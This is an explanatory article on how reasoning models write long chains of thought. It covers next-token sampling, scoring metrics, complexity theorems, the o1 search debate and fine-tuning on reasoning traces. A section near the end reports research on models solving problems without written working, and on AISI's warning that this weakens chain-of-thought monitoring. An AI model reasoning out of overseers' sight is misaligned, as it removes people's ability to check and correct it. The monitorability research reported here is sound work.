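# Long chains of thought in language models: one token stream, training on reasoning traces, and the self-correction, loops and exploration that result

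## How a language model writes out its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since 2024, their developers have trained them to work through hard problems in writing before answering, sometimes over thousands of words. This written work is called a *chain of thought*, and a model trained to produce one before it answers is called a *reasoning model*. The model generates the chain the same way it generates any other text, one small piece at a time.

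### Tokens and next-token prediction

A *token* is a word or part of a word, and developers fix the vocabulary of possible tokens before training starts. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain in *Large Language Models* with a three-letter alphabet. In the string abcababc, the most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, giving dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Run on a large body of English, the same procedure starts from roughly a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary in the tens of thousands, in which most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the German examples "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content), which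 are three tokens each.

In one example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, and so on through the vocabulary. If the program picks "all", it adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Repeating this produces text of any length. It also produces answers to questions, because a question followed by "A:" makes the start of an answer a probable continuation.

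The probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

$$\Pr(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts and so assumes nothing about language. The model estimates each factor on the right. In a chain of thought, each factor depends on every earlier token, including those the model wrote itself. Baptista and colleagues note that most models in use work this way, but they also describe alternatives that generate a whole block of text at once.

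### Sampling and temperature

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling instead picks a token at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Internally the network first gives each token w a raw score u, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores before that step:

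$$p_w = \frac{\exp(u_w/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v/\tau)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a vocabulary cut down to four tokens:

| Token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Sampling at a temperature (τ) of 1 uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and at very high temperatures every token is about equally likely.

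A chain of several thousand tokens involves several thousand such draws, and each draw changes the text that all later draws depend on. So a model given the same problem twice will usually write two different chains and may well reach two different answers.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and reasoning models

Base, fine-tuned and reasoning models all generate text by the procedure above. They differ in how they were trained. Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it.

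A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The base model for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

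Any training after that is fine-tuning, and two methods matter for reasoning. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of texts that developers have picked, such as instructions with good responses or problems with worked solutions. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the aim is better reasoning, the score depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard sequence for a current model as pretraining, then SFT on instructions, then training on human preferences between pairs of responses, then RL on problems with a clear right answer.

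Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, a text that works through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean that the model reasons as people do. Models learn to write these traces through fine-tuning, and the definition applies whether that was SFT on written reasoning, RL, or both. The boundary with other models isn't sharp, because a large base model will also write a chain of thought if the prompt contains a few examples of one, but a reasoning model does so without being prompted to. DeepSeek-AI found that putting examples in the prompt consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance.

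### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers first had language models write out their working because the models were bad at arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on addition problems of up to eight digits, with the schoolbook method written out column by column in a "scratchpad", including each carry. On nine- and ten-digit problems, models trained only on questions and answers failed completely, while models trained with a scratchpad did better the larger they were.

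A few weeks later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models could do this without extra training if the prompt included eight worked examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the prompt gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27 to a similar question about a cafeteria's apples. When the prompt also explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote out its own steps for the apples and reached the correct answer, 9. The method helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them. All these chains were at most a few sentences long.

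Long chains arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) credits large-scale RL and reports that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the chain. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain but not the raw chain. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published training recipe. DeepSeek-AI also trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model by RL alone, and its accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

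By July 2026, Raschka described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, then a week old, came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much to reason. micjm's blog post *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (November 2026) treats written reasoning as the default and reports that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, produce less of it than their competitors on the same tasks.

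### A short chain, step by step

The chain below is invented and far shorter than a real one. The problem is to count the two-digit primes whose digits sum to 10.

| Text of the chain | What it is |
|---|---|
| The digits must sum to 10, so I need to look at 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91. | Ordinary step |
| The even ones are not prime, and 55 is 5 × 11. That leaves 19, 37, 73 and 91. | Ordinary step |
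| So there are four. | Ordinary step, giving a first answer (wrong) |
| Wait, let me check 91. 7 × 13 = 91. | Check |
| So 91 is not prime, and four was wrong. | Retraction |
| The primes are 19, 37 and 73. The answer is three. | Final answer |

The model produced every line here token by token, using the procedure already described. No second program inspects the first answer and sends it back. The model could have stopped after "So there are four." It went on to check because the tokens that begin the check had some probability at that point and the model happened to sample them. "Wait" is a typical way for a check to begin. In a chain published by DeepSeek-AI, DeepSeek-R1-Zero breaks off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts to re-examine its steps.

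The retraction also doesn't delete anything. When the model writes "three", "So there are four" is still in the text, among the earlier tokens that "three" depends on.

### Scoring a model that answers differently each time

Two chains on the same problem can end differently, so a single attempt is a noisy measure of a model. Researchers therefore sample many chains and summarise the results, but different summaries can differ widely. For example, if a model attempts the prime problem five times, three chains might stop at "four", while two go on to check 91 and answer "three".

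*Pass@1* is the average accuracy of a single chain, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. *Pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of k chains is correct, so pass@5 is 100%. *Maj@k* scores only the most common answer among the k chains. Here that answer is "four", which is wrong, so maj@5 is 0%. On a full benchmark, each figure is an average over all the problems.

For values of k below the number of chains sampled, the standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. With n chains, of which c are correct, the estimate for one problem is

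$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k chains that contain no correct one. Five chains make ten pairs, and three of those pairs consist of two wrong chains, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 64%, is biased. They drew 200 samples per problem for their estimates. Pass@k rises quickly with k. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 correct samples out of 200 give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%.

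A high pass@k is less useful than it looks, because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They had automatic tests to find the program that worked, but a person with a hundred conflicting answers to a maths problem may have no such test. A bad chain can also reach the right answer by luck when answers are small whole numbers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in the right answer and found two that got there by coincidence.

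The best temperature also depends on the measure. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts help only if they differ. DeepSeek-AI tested DeepSeek-R1 at 0.6, sampling 64 chains per problem on the AIME.

Maj@k can be used in practice because it chooses an answer without an answer key. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct chains reach the same answer even by different routes, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, voting over 40 sampled chains per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any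 other answer, not more than half, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) specifies. That paper breaks ties at random.

Voting fails when many chains make the same mistake. In the prime example, the wrong chains all answer "four", because 91 is the only number on the list that is easily mistaken for a prime. With real models, voting can raise or lower accuracy. A vote over 64 chains raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83%, but lowered its score on the biology questions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

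## One stream of tokens and what feeding it back makes possible

As the prime-number example showed, a model cannot erase what it has written. It works in a single stream of tokens that starts with the user's problem, and it can only add to the end.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the process with a short recursion. Let x be the problem, let f be the function that takes a text and returns the next token, and let the dot mean joining two pieces of text. The text after k steps is then fᵏ(x), where

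$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

This version describes greedy decoding. With sampling, f draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities. Either way, f stays fixed because the network has the same parameters at the thousandth token as at the first. Only the text changes, so someone could stop a chain halfway, copy the text to another computer running the same model, and continue with the same probabilities. The software usually stores the network's internal results for earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.

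So the text is the model's working memory. The context window limits its size, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of that limit.

### How much work goes into one token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a fixed stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer replaces that vector with a new one. In a step called attention, the layer combines information from the vectors that the layer below produced for this token and all earlier tokens. After the top layer, the network turns the last token's final vector into probabilities for the next token.

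Within a layer, a transformer can compare thousands of tokens in parallel. But each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, and each layer can do one step, a network with 60 layers can do 60 steps before it has to output a token. The stored vectors of earlier tokens don't raise this limit, because the same 60 layers computed them.

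Writing a token extends the serial computation a model can do beyond a single pass through its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. The result comes out of the last layer, is written as a token, and goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can process it. A chain of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the layers, and each pass can build on the previous one.

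### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row in positions 1 to 5. Someone makes six swaps and asks for the final order.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | E A D C B |
| 6 | 3 and 5 | E A B C D |

To answer in one step, a model has to read the middle column and produce the last row directly. The cups that each swap moves depend on the earlier swaps. Swap 5 moves cups C and A, but without swap 4 it would have moved E and A. If the model writes the order after every swap, it needs only the previous row and one instruction to produce the next. Each step is then small, and the six-hundredth swap takes no more work than the sixth.

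A network can work out the result of a series of swaps without writing anything by combining the swaps in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Combining these results in pairs again gives the answer for six swaps in three rounds, and for a thousand swaps in ten. A network with enough layers can therefore handle quite long series in one step. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, and the number of layers is fixed. Nobody knows how to handle every length in a fixed number of rounds without making the network impractically wide.

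Li and colleagues tested almost exactly this task by training small transformers from scratch to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that wrote out the order after each rearrangement learned the task well.

The chain might instead have helped because training on it gives a network more information about how to solve the problem. To check, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate orders without getting them back as input. These did better than networks trained on final answers alone but worse than those with a chain, and the gap was largest for networks with few layers. The pattern was the same for repeated squaring modulo a prime, where a single layer was enough with a chain. But a network can add numbers modulo 7 in parallel, and shallow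 networks managed sums of moderate length without feeding anything back.

An earlier result fits this explanation. When Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only a row of dots before answering, about as many as a real chain would need, it did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra passes through its layers but carried no intermediate results from one pass to the next.

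### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The relevant class for a transformer without a chain is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. These circuits may get wider as inputs get longer, within polynomial limits, but not deeper. Their gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority". In the larger class NC¹, depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The still larger class P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

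Researchers believe that these classes get larger, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Most claims that a chain of thought adds power therefore rest on an assumption of this kind.

The cup problem is a standard test case because a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 implies that it is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one step for every number of swaps. This result applies only to five or more cups, since fixed-depth circuits can solve the problem with four.

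The main results, for an input of n tokens, are these:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| About n | All regular languages, including the cup problem | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for this to be a gain |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ ≠ P, for this to be a gain |

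The second row means that very short chains are useless in theory. Li and colleagues explain that a wide circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten, and if each token can take two values, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. Their proof covers numbers stored without an exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal had a looser bound, which places such transformers in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Assuming that L is smaller than the class NL, even this bound means that such transformers can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, which is the standard hard problem for NL.

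A regular language, in the third row, is anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass over the input. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them. A transformer can do the same by writing down the current state after each token of the input.

For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine moves along a tape and overwrites symbols on it, which a stream that only grows cannot do. Instead, each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the current symbol, the transformer adds up all past moves to get the machine's position, looks for the most recent step at which the machine was in the same place, and reads what it wrote there. Older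 entries remain in the text, but the transformer no longer uses them. The result is a general exchange rate between written tokens and computing time:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t(n) tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. Each written token lets a transformer simulate at least one step of a Turing machine. With about n² tokens, a transformer can solve the one-way-street problem.

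Li and colleagues reach a similar result using circuits. In their construction, each token the transformer writes is the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might compute "not x₁" and then combine the result with x₂ using "and". If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the first gate, uses attention to fetch that 1 and x₂, and writes 1 for the second gate. T tokens are therefore enough for any circuit with T gates.

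Another of their results needs no unproven assumption. Without a chain, a network that stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without the majority gate. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With a chain, the model can do this easily by writing whether the count so far is "odd" or "even" after each digit.

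### What the theorems leave out

All of these proofs show that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal construct theirs by hand and do not analyse whether training would find them. Li and colleagues trained networks, but on chains written by a program that used a known method. Hard mathematics problems usually have no such program, and a model has to learn which intermediate results are worth writing down. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to real trained models is "a central challenge" for the field.

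The networks in the proofs are also somewhat unlike real ones. Merrill and Sabharwal need attention that divides its weight evenly among some tokens and ignores the rest, as well as a modified normalisation step. A 2026 proof cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta narrows that gap by showing that transformers with the usual softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every length.

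More important in practice, the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular model will lose track of the cups after twenty swaps or two thousand. A polynomial number of steps can also be too many to run, and Merrill and Sabharwal think it is probably intractable for a large transformer. The proofs also assume that every token is correct, but errors can accumulate in a real chain.

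### Tree search, parallel samples and hidden vectors

Another way to use more computation on a problem is tree search, which keeps many unfinished chains while a program outside the model decides which of them to extend. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of slides by Rush and Ritter from 2024, describes two versions. In beam search, the model proposes many possible next steps, a scoring function ranks them, and the program keeps the best. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks a promising partial chain, has the model propose about five next steps, and continues one of them to a final answer. It then updates a success count for every partial chain along that path. When choosing which partial chain to extend, the program favours those that have often led to correct answers, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

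Parallel sampling, which majority voting relies on, is simpler. Each chain is a separate stream, so if the model finds a mistake in one, it cannot use that finding in the others. The section on exploration below covers how best to divide compute between more chains and longer ones.

A single stream can also contain a search. Rush and Ritter describe Stream of Search, a method in which a program runs a tree search with backtracking and writes the whole search, including dead ends, as one text. A model trained on such texts can write out a search on its own, with no program to manage the branches. Because it has no separate store of unfinished chains, it can return to an earlier idea only by picking it up again from the text, where the abandoned attempts also take up space.

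The last alternative, *latent reasoning*, does without written steps. The model passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. Like a chain of thought, this allows more serial computation than one pass through the layers. It can also carry more information between steps, because a vector contains thousands of numbers, while a token is a single choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits. The drawback is that people can't read the vectors.

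### The dispute over o1

OpenAI published a few sample chains of thought from o1 and very little about the method. Outsiders argued for months after the release over whether o1 wrote a single stream of tokens or ran a hidden tree search.

It was reasonable to suspect that o1 ran a search. OpenAI's chart showed accuracy rising with the computation spent on each answer, which suggested that the company could turn up a setting such as the number of branches. Noam Brown, who had helped build a superhuman poker program that relied on search, led a team working on search at OpenAI. The sample chains also looked like a search, with o1 listing options, dropping one and trying another.

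Nathan Lambert at first thought that o1 looked one step ahead and used a verifier to score the options. By December 2024 he had changed his mind, and *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that o1 generates one long chain and was trained with a great deal of RL. He pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn its chart without any adjustable setting, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length, and plotting each group's accuracy. (This works only if every group contains a similar mix of problems, since otherwise the hard ones collect among the long answers.) He also had evidence from training a model called Tulu 3 with rewards for correct answers alone. When his team trained it for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". A reader commented on the post that OpenAI had called o1 a model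 rather than a system, and that each sample chain read as a single line of text.

Rush and Ritter considered several possible answers to the question. One was a search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. They noted in its favour that AlphaZero was a major success in RL and that the approach could use more computing power during training. Their reasons for doubting it were the resources needed to keep many unfinished chains open, the complexity of the algorithm, and comments and rumours from OpenAI. They assumed throughout that the finished product was one language model writing one coherent chain.

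Even under this assumption, OpenAI could have used a tree search during training to find good chains and then trained o1 to write them in one go. So "did o1 use search?" could be a question about training or about how o1 produces an answer, and people who seemed to disagree were sometimes answering different questions.

DeepSeek-R1 later showed that RL on single chains was enough to get results of this kind. A hidden search was therefore not needed to explain them, although DeepSeek-R1 could not show what OpenAI had done. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project named RLSlow, and describes them as unlocking the ability of pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". This fits a single stream better than an external search program. The evidence as a whole also suggests that o1 produced its answers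 in a single stream, but whether a tree search helped to produce its training data remains unknown.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Even with a single stream of tokens, a reader can't see what the layers compute between one token and the next, which can include weighing up alternatives. The clearest demonstration comes from *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026), which studied Huginn, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its vectors through the same block of four layers repeatedly. Cui and Ye ran the block 30 times, the equivalent of 120 layers in sequence. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so its final layers can turn the vectors into an answer at any point, and Cui and Ye could see which answer was ahead after each repetition.

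The experiment used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One question says that starfish are not fish and asks what they are classified as. At first all four options were about equally likely. Then "fish" became the most likely, and after more repetitions the model switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions and a different one then led for at least three and won. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, where a random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Questions with plausible wrong options also took 54% more repetitions to settle than the same questions with silly ones. (The abstract turns this into a 54% shortening, but 54% more in one direction is only about 35% less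 in the other.)

The paper goes too far in calling the switches error correction, since only 52% of them ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in those without, which Cui and Ye take as proof that revising made the model more accurate. But they did not test this by preventing the model from switching, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of question. The study also covers only one small model and a small set of questions. Still, it shows that a model can favour one answer and then move to another without writing a word.

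Ordinary reasoning models can do less of this, but they are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, had models answer mathematics problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This concerns AISI because developers read chains of thought to check what a model is doing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.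 Outside researchers had raised the same worry about Astra three months earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

These figures are consistent with the theorems. A fixed stack of layers must run out of serial steps at some length, but the theorems don't specify that length. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may contain few steps that must be done one after another, and a student does many things in sequence that a transformer can do in parallel.

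*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines the causes of models' ability to reason without a written chain. One cause is that base models have become better at predicting text, which is usually measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a written chain. If this link holds, the ability will grow with ordinary progress in pretraining, even if no developer aims for it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link and calls for every leading developer to publish its own figures.

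The OpenAI study also found that some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. Astra may be an example, since draganover cites a press report that it is a looped transformer, like Huginn.

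## What supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI's researchers used for base models, is calculated from the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces. In SFT on reasoning, the model learns to predict *reasoning traces*, which are chains of thought recorded as training data. A cheap way to make a reasoning model is to fine-tune one model, the student, on traces from an existing reasoning model, the teacher. This is a form of *distillation*.

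### The loss at one token

Training needs a number for how badly the model predicts a trace. For a problem x and a trace of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, including the final answer, this number is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and log is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss over all traces. The loss usually excludes the problem's tokens. In *s1*, for example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed the loss only on traces and answers.

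Suppose a trace continues "So there are four" with "Wait", and the model gave "Wait" a probability of 0.05. The loss at that token is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Training pushes up the correct token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for the first of these probabilities, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the third. Training therefore acts mostly on tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

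The token "Wait" adds the same loss as a comma with the same probability, even when it starts a check. The loss is also calculated the same way whether or not the trace reaches the right answer.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss on individual tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Before training, the model gave about 55% of the tokens a probability above 0.9, which means a loss below 0.1. After training, that share was about 75%. Many of these tokens were routine, such as the digits of a simple sum. The high-loss tokens included "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now", where a chain moves to a new step or idea. The average loss on a sample of them fell from 3.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability rising from 0.03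 to about 0.2. So a good part of what SFT changes is how likely the model is to make such moves.

A model also has to learn when to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version of their model on traces cut off at 4,096 tokens. The cutoff removed the end of 74% of the traces, so this version saw few examples of a chain ending and an answer beginning. On the 2024 AIME, it wrote an average of 20,721 tokens per problem and solved 30%. A version trained on whole traces averaged 6,984 tokens and solved 50%.

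### Training on someone else's text

In the formula, each prediction depends on the earlier tokens of the trace, even where the model would have written something else. A model that gives "Wait" a probability of 0.05 would probably have continued differently, but training still uses "Wait" as context for predicting the next token. This is called *teacher forcing*. It makes training fast because the whole trace exists in advance, so a transformer can process all its positions in parallel.

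When the student later solves a problem, it has to continue its own text. Suppose it writes that 7 × 13 is 93 and concludes that 91 is prime. If the teacher never makes this mistake, no trace shows how to continue after it, and the student may build on the false result. Even a one-token difference can change the final answer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, even under greedy decoding, rounding differences between runs could make two chains diverge after thousands of identical tokens and reach entirely different answers.

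Longer chains make this worse. As a rough calculation, if each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that the model never repairs, about 90% of chains with 100 steps avoid one, but only 37% of chains with 1,000 steps do. Traces that contain corrections help because they show how to recover from mistakes, but they only cover mistakes the teacher made, and the student may make different ones.

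RL and *on-policy distillation* avoid the mismatch by training on the student's own text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a chain and then learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives at each token.

### What a thousand traces can do

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then drew most of their final 1,000 questions from the rest, covering 50 fields and favouring long traces. Only 53.6% of the final traces were correct. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and produced a model called s1.

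Choosing the questions carefully seems to have mattered. A model trained on 1,000 random questions scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, while one trained on the chosen set scored 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 questions took about 56 times as much computation and gave 53.3%, which is only one more problem correct on a 30-problem exam.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They reduced tens of millions of problems to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed to solve, collected solutions from people and several models, and kept those with a clear structure and frequent checks. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and programming. All three teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already learned to follow instructions but did not write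 long chains.

| Training set | Traces | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, traces from Gemini | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| s1.1, same questions, traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | 17,000 | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The three teams report different "before" figures for the same model, so their tests were not equivalent. The gains are much larger than the differences between those figures.

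Li, Cao and colleagues raised a model's AIME score to 40.0% by training it on 4,618 long reasoning traces. Training the same model on short worked solutions instead lowered its score to 13.3%, so extra practice in mathematics does not explain the gain. Responses grew to an average of 15,902 tokens with the long traces, compared with 687 with the short solutions. Training the whole network worked only about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (here less than 5% of the total) and leaves the original ones unchanged. This suggests that the model did not have to acquire much new knowledge.

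### Forcing a chain to continue

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested a way to lengthen a chain of thought after training. When s1 is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds "Wait" to the text, and the model continues from there. In their example, s1 first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the added "Wait" and gets three.

On the 2024 AIME, two forced continuations with "Wait" raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3%, and four raised it to 56.7%, a total gain of two problems out of 30. The gain levelled off at six, and according to the paper, blocking the ending too often can send the model into loops. Two continuations with "Hmm", with "Alternatively" or with no added word left the score at 50.0%, so "Wait" beat these alternatives by only one problem. For s1.1, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, forcing continuations made no difference on either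 the 2024 or the 2025 exam.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried forced continuation on other models and found that answers usually stayed the same and sometimes switched back and forth. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered 9.11, changed to 9.8 after the first "Wait" and went back to 9.11 after the second. Wu also separated the effect of forced continuation from that of cutting chains off early, the other half of the s1 method. Most of s1's published curve, in which accuracy rises with chain length, came from cutting chains off early. Models never trained on long traces produced the same kind of curve, because any model does worse if it has to answer before it has finished reasoning.

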